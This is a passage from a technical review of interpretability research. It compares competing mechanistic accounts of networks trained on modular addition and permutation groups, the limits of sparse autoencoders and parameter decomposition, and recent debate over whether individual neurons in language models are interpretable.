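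This account is less detailed than Clock or Pizza. It describes which numbers each neuron responds to but not how the network combines a and b, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. It is therefore compatible with both, but it can't show that they combine a and b in the same way.

The coset description is also nearly a translation of the finding that each neuron uses one frequency, since f determines d and every wave is positive on some approximate coset. But it adds a prediction for composite moduli. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value for all numbers that share a remainder modulo 6, so it picks out exact cosets. If networks work similarly to the theorem, they should favor such frequencies, and all the architectures the researchers tested did.

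*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also offers an explanation for a further group of algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* had classed only 34% of its one-layer transformers as circular, partly because some embeddings traced lines or looping curves when plotted with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. The later paper attributes the curves to plots that pair components from two different frequencies. If so, the odd shapes came from the analyst's choice of axes. This can't fully explain the low share, because the circularity test rates each component separately. Some components must have mixed several frequencies, which can happen in PCA when two are about equally strong.

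### Disc, circle or doughnut

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, 2025) drew the stronger conclusion that transformers implement the same algorithm whether their attention is constant or trainable, and that the Clock does not occur naturally.

The researchers assumed that each neuron in the first hidden layer receives cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ), where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons at that frequency depend on only two numbers, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza average, and they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on all four coordinates, cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's angle sum would form a circle, which does not occur in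 either case.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues distinguished these shapes by their Betti numbers, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly produced discs. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together produced tori. The researchers also examined the two trained networks that *The Clock and the Pizza* used as its typical examples. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed a disc at the frequencies they plotted, and two principal components explained over 99% of the variation.

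In at least 703 further networks, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. In both kinds of transformer, most of these pairs lay near the line a = b, as they would if the phases were equal. The two kinds' distributions differed by only about 0.03 on a standard measure of distance.

A disc in the trainable-attention network is a problem for the Clock account, in which attention adds the angles before the neurons receive them. But Betti numbers describe only the shape of a set of points, and networks can produce the same shape in different ways. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared gradient symmetricity with the same distance measure, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.77 apart. A network that used the embeddings only through their sum would have a gradient symmetricity of 1, so the trainable attention must do more than sum the embeddings. They also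 found that a few first-layer neurons in the trainable-attention networks responded directly to a + b, and they describe attention there as a weak non-linearity.

In an earlier abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reported more cautiously that both architectures contain both patterns, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and in the scores. This account fits the evidence better than the claim that the Clock never occurs. For Nanda and colleagues' type of network, it suggests that the account of the circles and frequencies can stand, but that multiplication in the attention layer is at most part of how the network adds.

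### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

A second dispute concerns permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S₅. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. The order matters, unlike in addition. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a separate embedding for each of the two inputs.

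*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained such networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every permutation g, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that can't be split into smaller ones, and S₅ has seven. In this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and this algorithm becomes the Clock.

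Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. The permutations that leave item 5 in place form a subgroup, meaning that combining any two of them gives another. Sorting all 120 permutations by where they move item 5 produces five sets of 24, the cosets of this subgroup.

In one of their examples, a neuron helps detect whether the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. This depends on two facts: the place to which the first permutation moves item 5, and the place from which the second permutation fills place 1. The neuron receives one number for each:

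| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves item 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second permutation fills place 1 from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel if and only if the two places are the same. If the first permutation moves item 5 to place 4 and the second fills place 1 from place 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron then fires, which counts against every candidate that moves item 5 to place 1. If the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the neuron doesn't detect the mismatch, but another neuron with the opposite signs can detect it. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of item and place hold is enough to identify any permutation.

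Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six items. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best accounted for its inputs. Over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and for most of them the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. The researchers then changed the S₅ networks in ways for which the coset account makes clear predictions:

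| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of one input only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result is the most surprising, because changing a trained network's non-linearity would normally damage the network. Under the coset account, the change should help, since a neuron with an absolute value responds to mismatches in both directions. The matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement.

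Stander and colleagues argued that the two accounts can't be equivalent, because S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation (+1 for some permutations and −1 for the others). They also argued that the scores appear to follow the trace because the number of cosets containing both ab and c correlates with the trace.

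### An account that combines both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) found that each account described a real property of the neurons, but neither explained how the neurons work together. The first property is that a neuron's weights, as a function of the permutation, are a weighted sum of the matrix entries of a single irrep. The second is that the weights are constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

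A function can be a sum of one irrep's matrix entries without being constant on cosets. One example is the trace of S₅'s standard four-dimensional irrep, which has its highest value only at the identity permutation and so can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. Conversely, a function that is constant on cosets can combine several irreps. As descriptions of the weights, the two accounts are therefore not translations of each other, but they don't conflict.

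A function with both properties has a more specific form, which Wu and colleagues describe with a "ρ-set", a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ only rearrange. For the standard irrep of S₅, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each permutation's matrix rearranges these vectors in the same way that the permutation rearranges the five items. For permutations of four items, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

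Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and a direction v that all the neurons in the circuit share. For inputs x and y and a candidate z, its weights are (up to scaling):

- from the first input: bᵀρ(x)v
- from the second input: −vᵀρ(y)b′
- to the candidate's score: −bᵀρ(z)b′

The circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair (b, b′), which makes 25 for the set of five vectors. The sum over these neurons depends only on ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹), and z is the correct answer exactly when x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that moves nothing. Wu and colleagues proved that, for some irreps, the sum is always largest when z is the correct answer.

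The matrix and coset accounts conflict as algorithms because they describe the hidden layer differently. The ρ-set circuit is closer to the coset account on this point. Each neuron adds one number from each input and applies a ReLU, and the network never has to compute the matrix ρ(xy). But the output scores are weighted sums of matrix entries, which is why the matrix account fitted them so well. The coset account is a less detailed description of the same neurons, since bᵀρ(x)v has the same value for all permutations whose matrices act on b in the same way.

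Unlike the earlier accounts, the ρ-set account also explains why networks learn the standard irrep of S₅ much more often than the sign-standard irrep. Both have four dimensions, but the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for sign-standard, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the irreps, how often networks learn them follows the order of their smallest ρ-set sizes, not their dimensions.

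Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each into a program that reads a network's weights and computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S₅, which had an average actual accuracy of 100%. The coset program gave a bound of 0% for every network. The ρ-set program gave an average bound of 50.4%, with bounds near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

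All 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier papers described, but Wu and colleagues found by inspection that their ρ-set account did not hold in 45 of them. In those networks, either the supposedly shared direction v differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The account is therefore incomplete, though it is strong for the other 55 networks, where the average guarantee was 91.7%.

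The coset account could still be correct despite its 0%, because a program has to assume the worst about anything its explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The low figure does show that the account leaves a lot open, since many different weights would cancel in the right places and most would not make a good network.

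Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account couldn't hold, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results in the table are weaker support for it than they appear.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* takes the coset result as support for a conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but its appendix describes something closer to the ρ-set account. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm requires the embeddings to contain the entries of rotation matrices, and the paper reports that this does not generally hold in its modular addition networks. The embedding values instead fit scaled projections of those matrices onto a single direction, the same kind of projection as bᵀρ(x)v.

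## Do sparse dictionaries recover the model's features or their own assumptions?

Researchers can't derive a basis for language from the algebra of the task, as they could for modular addition, so they usually learn a dictionary of features from the network's activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its design contains several assumptions about how a network stores features, and these can change which features the SAE finds.

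### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of non-negative numbers, called the code:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of dictionary entries d₁, d₂ and so on, which are directions of length 1 (plus a constant vector, left out here):

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The dictionary usually has many more entries than h has coordinates. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

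‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Here it is the sum of the coefficients, called the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because its encoder keeps only the k largest coefficients. A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each entry, and its penalty counts the active entries.

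Each part of a sparse autoencoder assumes something about the network. The decoder assumes that features are fixed directions that add up. Because coefficients can't be negative, a feature and its opposite need separate entries. The penalty assumes that few features are active at once. The encoder assumes that one weighted sum and a threshold can detect a feature. The reconstruction loss assumes that large components of the activation vector matter most, although later layers may depend on a small one.

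### How the penalty changes the answer

Suppose a network stores "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a text about dogs produces (1, 1), while a text about any other animal produces (1, 0).

A dictionary with the two true directions gives dog texts the code (1, 1), which has a sparsity penalty of 2. If the "dog" entry is replaced with a merged entry halfway between the two directions, (0.71, 0.71), a coefficient of 1.41 on that entry rebuilds (1, 1) without the "animal" entry. The penalty falls to 1.41, and the number of active entries falls from two to one. Texts about other animals still use the "animal" entry, with a penalty of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so a sparsity penalty of any strength favours the merged one.

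The two dictionaries are bases for the same plane, so an analyst can translate between them. The amount of "animal" in the vector is the first coefficient plus 0.71 times the second. But labeling the first entry "animal" is a mistake, because that entry is inactive on dogs. Ablating the entry would have no effect on dog texts, even if the network uses "animal" to process them.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They proved that when a specific feature occurs only with a more general one, moving the general feature's direction into the specific feature's entry keeps the reconstruction perfect and steadily lowers the penalty. In their version the penalty falls from 2 to 1, because they let the merged entry be longer than 1. They also trained an SAE with four entries on artificial data with four perpendicular features. It recovered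 all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE merged that pair and still recovered the other two.

The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. An SAE on one of its early layers had an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S, but on "short" that entry was inactive and an entry for the word itself was active instead. The researchers had used a classifier trained on labelled examples to find a "starts with S" direction. The "short" entry pointed only slightly in this direction, but its coefficient was about five times as large as the "starts with S" entry's usual one. Ablating the "short" entry had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the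 entry. The model used the information that "short" starts with S, but an analyst looking at the "starts with S" entry would have missed it.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption. A larger dictionary often replaces one general entry with several narrow ones, such as separate entries for words that start with "L" and "l". The general and narrow entries differ only in level of detail, and an analyst can group the narrow ones again. Absorption is harder to repair because the exceptions look arbitrary, so the analyst doesn't know which other entries to add.

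### Larger dictionaries do not settle the matter

If SAEs found a network's true features, a large enough dictionary might list all of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further).

One study trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. To test whether the smaller dictionaries were complete, the researchers inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Entries unlike anything in the smaller dictionary (with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every entry) tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Compared with the 768-entry dictionary,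 the 1,536-entry one had 657 such entries, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough, with two active for each object, but a dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one entry is then active for each object, which lowers the sparsity penalty. This requires only enough entries, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply another.

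To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the entries of a 49,152-entry dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the entries, so the parts often don't fully account for an entry. The second SAE was also designed to be sparse, so its own entries may not be atomic.

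### The same data, a different random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, changing only the random starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 entries and saw the same data in the same order. They then paired the entries of one SAE with those of the other to maximize average similarity. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

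Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42% of their dictionary entries. After seven more were trained, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries still had no match in any of the other eight. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with dictionary size.

Many of the unshared entries were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the entry was active. So the fact that an entry is interpretable doesn't indicate that another run would find it.

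Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which entries fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active at a time. They called an entry stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared different kinds of SAE at about the same sparsity:

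| SAE type | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable method in this table was also the least accurate. The numbers look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. More training did not remove the instability, since TopK's unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

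The unstable entries mattered less to the network. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable entries were also active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. The stable entries come from GPT-2's training, since most of them disappeared when its weights were random.

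Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable entries are different bases for the same region of activation space. If twenty features lie in one plane, a few other directions in that plane can often describe the same data about equally well, and the random initialization determines which ones the SAE finds. The researchers built artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. The 80 spread-out features reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

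GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The subspace spanned by one run's unstable entries captured the unstable entries of other runs almost as well as its own. But these subspaces were far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, so finding them again in other runs narrows down the underlying features much less than it did in the artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other causes may explain some of the instability.

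### Each encoder suits a particular geometry

The instability described so far occurs among SAEs of the same kind. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of encoder can detect only features with certain geometries, and that these geometries differ between types.

Suppose a network stores "warm" at 1 and "hot" at 3 along the same direction, with 0 for neither. A ReLU entry is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If it is inactive at 0 and active at 1, it must also be active at 3, so no ReLU entry can detect "warm" alone. ReLU and JumpReLU entries can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, so whether one entry is active depends on the others. This allows more flexible boundaries, but fixing k builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number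 of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored entries by F1, which is 1 when an entry is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

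They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation vector to a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Its best entries perfectly matched parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and some object classes in an image model.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle these geometries, so its success on the artificial clusters is unsurprising. The parts of speech and object classes are also the researchers' own categories, so a perfect match doesn't prove that the network computes with them. The experiments do show that an analyst can't conclude that a network lacks a concept just because one type of SAE failed to find it. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best choice in general. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept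 Manifolds?* (2026) describes the underlying choice as between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points, which matters most for features that lie on curves.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

One reply to these results is that sparse codes can be unique under some conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for a fixed dictionary. The "spark" of a dictionary is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, so that at least one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different codes that each use at most m entries. Subtracting one such code from the other would give a combination of at most 2m entries that adds up to zero, so those entries would be linearly dependent, contradicting the condition on the spark.

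A dictionary with "animal", "dog" and the merged entry has a spark of 3, because any two entries are linearly independent but all three lie in one plane. The condition therefore guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single entry. Codes with two entries can be ambiguous. For example, (1, 1) can be written as "animal" plus "dog" or as the merged entry alone.

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which requires stronger conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two SAEs will find nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the entries, if:

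- both reconstruct the activations with little error
- the entries active on any two inputs are, taken together, close to perpendicular
- the coefficients take sufficiently varied values
- the entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The last condition requires, among other things, that for every entry, some pairs of inputs share that entry and no other. The true code for animals and dogs fails this test because any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal", while the merged code passes. So even if training always gave the same dictionary, that dictionary could be the one with absorption. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs, and they point out that researchers can't measure agreement with the true concepts when nobody knows them.

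Other theorems guarantee recovery of the true features but assume more about the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites one that requires features to be extremely sparse and no two to point even partly in the same direction.

Nelson and colleagues also changed the SAE to bring it closer to their conditions. They allowed negative coefficients, penalised entries that were far from perpendicular, and let the encoder refine its code over five steps. On artificial data with 4,096 true directions, these changes raised the average similarity of matched entries between runs from 0.61 for a standard TopK SAE to 0.999. On activations from Pythia 160M, they lowered it from 0.81 to 0.80, even though the reconstruction improved. Allowing negative coefficients alone gave the highest similarity there, 0.87. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training process,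 but the real activations may also lack the structure of the artificial data.

Other methods make dictionaries more stable without a uniqueness proof. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most frequently recurring ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one. *Enforcing Orderedness* ranks the entries so that the first few must reconstruct the activations as well as possible before later ones add detail.

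Stability is useful, but a method can be stable because it makes the same assumption every time. Principal component analysis, for example, almost always gives the same directions when repeated on the same data, and those directions need not be the network's features.

### Does a dictionary need to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Nelson and colleagues, however, argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, the mechanisms can't both be right.

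Who is right depends on the claim. Two dictionaries that describe the same plane with different directions contradict each other only if an analyst also claims that the network computes with one particular set. A direction only needs to have the desired effect to be useful for steering a model's behaviour. But some researchers hoped that a full list of features would let them verify that a model will never lie, and a dictionary that lacks more than half of the entries another run would find is a poor basis for that guarantee.

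One compromise is to make claims only about what recurs. Hu and colleagues use the recurring subspaces as an example of an explanation that is stable at one level but unstable at a more detailed one.

### Decomposing the weights instead

SAEs describe a network's activations but not the weights that compute them. Parameter decomposition, introduced in 2025, therefore splits up the weights. Recent versions express each weight matrix as a sum of components that each read one direction from the input and write one direction to the output.

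As with activations, there are many ways to do this. A matrix that copies a two-number vector can copy each coordinate separately, or it can copy the vector's extent along two perpendicular axes at any other angle. The components add up to the same matrix either way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore look for components that meet four requirements:

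- They add up to the network's weights.
- As few as possible are needed on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded ones leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The methods differ mainly in how they identify which components matter for an input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimates each component's influence on the output and keeps the most influential ones. Stochastic parameter decomposition learns to predict which components matter and checks the predictions by partly removing the others at random. Bushnaq and colleagues' method searches for the removals that do the most damage, which is a stricter test.

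The third requirement rules out some of the combinations that SAEs can learn. In the example with colours and shapes, "blue square" plus "red circle" is the same vector as "blue circle" plus "red square". A component that reads a single direction therefore can't respond only to blue squares, because its responses to the two pairs must add up to the same total. An SAE entry can respond only to blue squares because it has a threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the requirement should prevent feature splitting, and they found less of it than in transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict a layer's output from its input.

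But the requirements don't rule out the merged entry for dogs. In the copying matrix example, the inputs are (1, 0) for other animals and (1, 1) for dogs. One component can read the first number minus the second and write (1, 0), while another reads the second number and writes (1, 1). Together they copy every vector exactly. The first component reads 0 on dogs and the second reads 0 on other animals, so each input needs only one component. The decomposition into "animal" and "dog" needs two components for dogs, so the second requirement favours the merged version, as the sparsity penalty did.

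Parameter decomposition also relies on assumptions. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise there would be no separate parts to find. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that other researchers question whether mechanisms simply add up in the weights. The choice of inputs also matters because it determines which components count as needed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) makes this choice explicit by looking only for the components that process a chosen set of inputs, which also saves computation.

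Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried to go further in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which components the model uses, so they learn the components together with a sparse dictionary of activations, in which each entry switches one component on or off.

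Cao and colleagues compared their method with Bushnaq and colleagues' on a single weight matrix of Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with Cao and colleagues' components and 20% of the time with Bushnaq and colleagues', which is no better than guessing. This suggests that activations help to find components that people can interpret. However, Cao and colleagues' components depend on a sparse dictionary, which brings back the assumptions that parameter decomposition might have avoided.

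## Are individual neurons the network's own basis?

Sparse dictionaries and weight decompositions both add their own assumptions. A researcher could avoid some of these by studying neurons, which exist before anyone trains a second network and also form a privileged basis. But for years most researchers thought that a single neuron usually responds to a mix of unrelated things. In late 2026, several groups argued that this view was largely mistaken.

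### Two early tests

Szegedy and colleagues asked in 2013 whether single neurons in image networks were special. They picked a neuron, found the images that activated it most strongly and looked for what those images had in common. Then they did the same for random directions, each of which mixes all the neurons in a layer. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the neurons seemed no more interpretable than the random mixtures.

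This test was lenient because images that score highly along any given direction tend to have similar activation vectors, so they often look alike, and a person looking for a theme will usually find one.

Bau and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit in a layer, they marked the area of every image where the unit was most active and measured its overlap with each labelled concept. A unit with enough overlap counted as a detector for that concept. When they rotated the layer at random and repeated the test, far fewer concepts had a detector, even though a classifier could work just as well from the rotated layer.

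The rotation test shows that neurons line up with human concepts better than random directions do, but not that they line up better than all other directions. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of its activations. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Principal components are also a rotation of the neurons, but the analyst fits this rotation to the data.

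### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Superposition would produce them, but they can also occur without it. If a layer with two neurons stores "cat" as (2, 1) and "car" as (1, 2), both neurons respond to both concepts, although there are only two features. A change of basis separates these concepts completely. With three or more features in the same two neurons, no basis can give each feature its own axis, and the analyst needs a larger dictionary.

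Superposition became the leading explanation, so researchers turned to dictionary learning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an Anthropic paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, reviewed several strategies, including training models without superposition, and pursued dictionary learning. The median neuron in the small one-layer model it studied scored 0 for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14.

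Learned features have an advantage over neurons in such comparisons because their encoders usually have a threshold that sets weak activations to zero. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* tested whether this explained the difference in scores. Even without the threshold, the learned features still scored significantly better than neurons or random directions.

### The case that networks are "already clean"

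Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks researchers misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, re-examines an image model called InceptionV1. One of the model's circuits appeared to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons, as if storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

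The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer of the retrained model easily interpretable. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones. The superposition hypothesis predicts the opposite, because features should share neurons more in a smaller network.

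The old and new networks both had a privileged basis, because their non-linearities acted on single neurons. This was not enough to make the neurons readable. The difference in readability came from how well each architecture let the deep layers learn.

For language models, Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B. Its neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, which gives

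a ≈ gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

When g is large and positive, the activation is strongly positive if u is large and positive, and strongly negative if u is large and negative. So one neuron responds to two different input directions, adding its output vector for one and subtracting it for the other. Cammarata treats these two "poles" as separate units. By the essay's preliminary estimates, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

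These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and regards it as a single job that has expanded. Someone who saw only the trained neuron could reasonably count two. The claim about growth is easier to test than the percentages, because researchers can follow a neuron through training and see whether its second use grew out of its first.

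The percentages also depend on which activations the analyst ignores as too weak. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts both problems, advises readers to treat the figures as a rough guide, and doubts that much in interpretability depends on them.

### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

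A result like this depends on the basis. In a randomly rotated basis, the activations would roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% of the coordinates would hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length. Discarding the rest would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%, although squared length is only a rough guide to how much a coordinate affects the loss.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on single neurons and describe them in plain language. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

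- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the simulated values into the network in place of the real ones. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage that ablating the neuron had caused.
- A model wrote new text from the description, and this made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

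The simulation result is the most impressive of these, because the description has to be good enough to reproduce part of what the neuron does. The 95% is easier to achieve with random text. The description "sports" would distinguish text that activates a tennis-score neuron from most random passages, but not from a passage about golf.

All of these results concern strong activations, and the headline figures are for neurons alone. The results show that people can describe neurons usefully, but showing that neurons are special requires running the same tests on other directions. Tigges and colleagues do include random-direction baselines in their circuit analysis.

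The sparsity figure also changes when researchers measure more of the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left the always-on "shared" expert untouched. When its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

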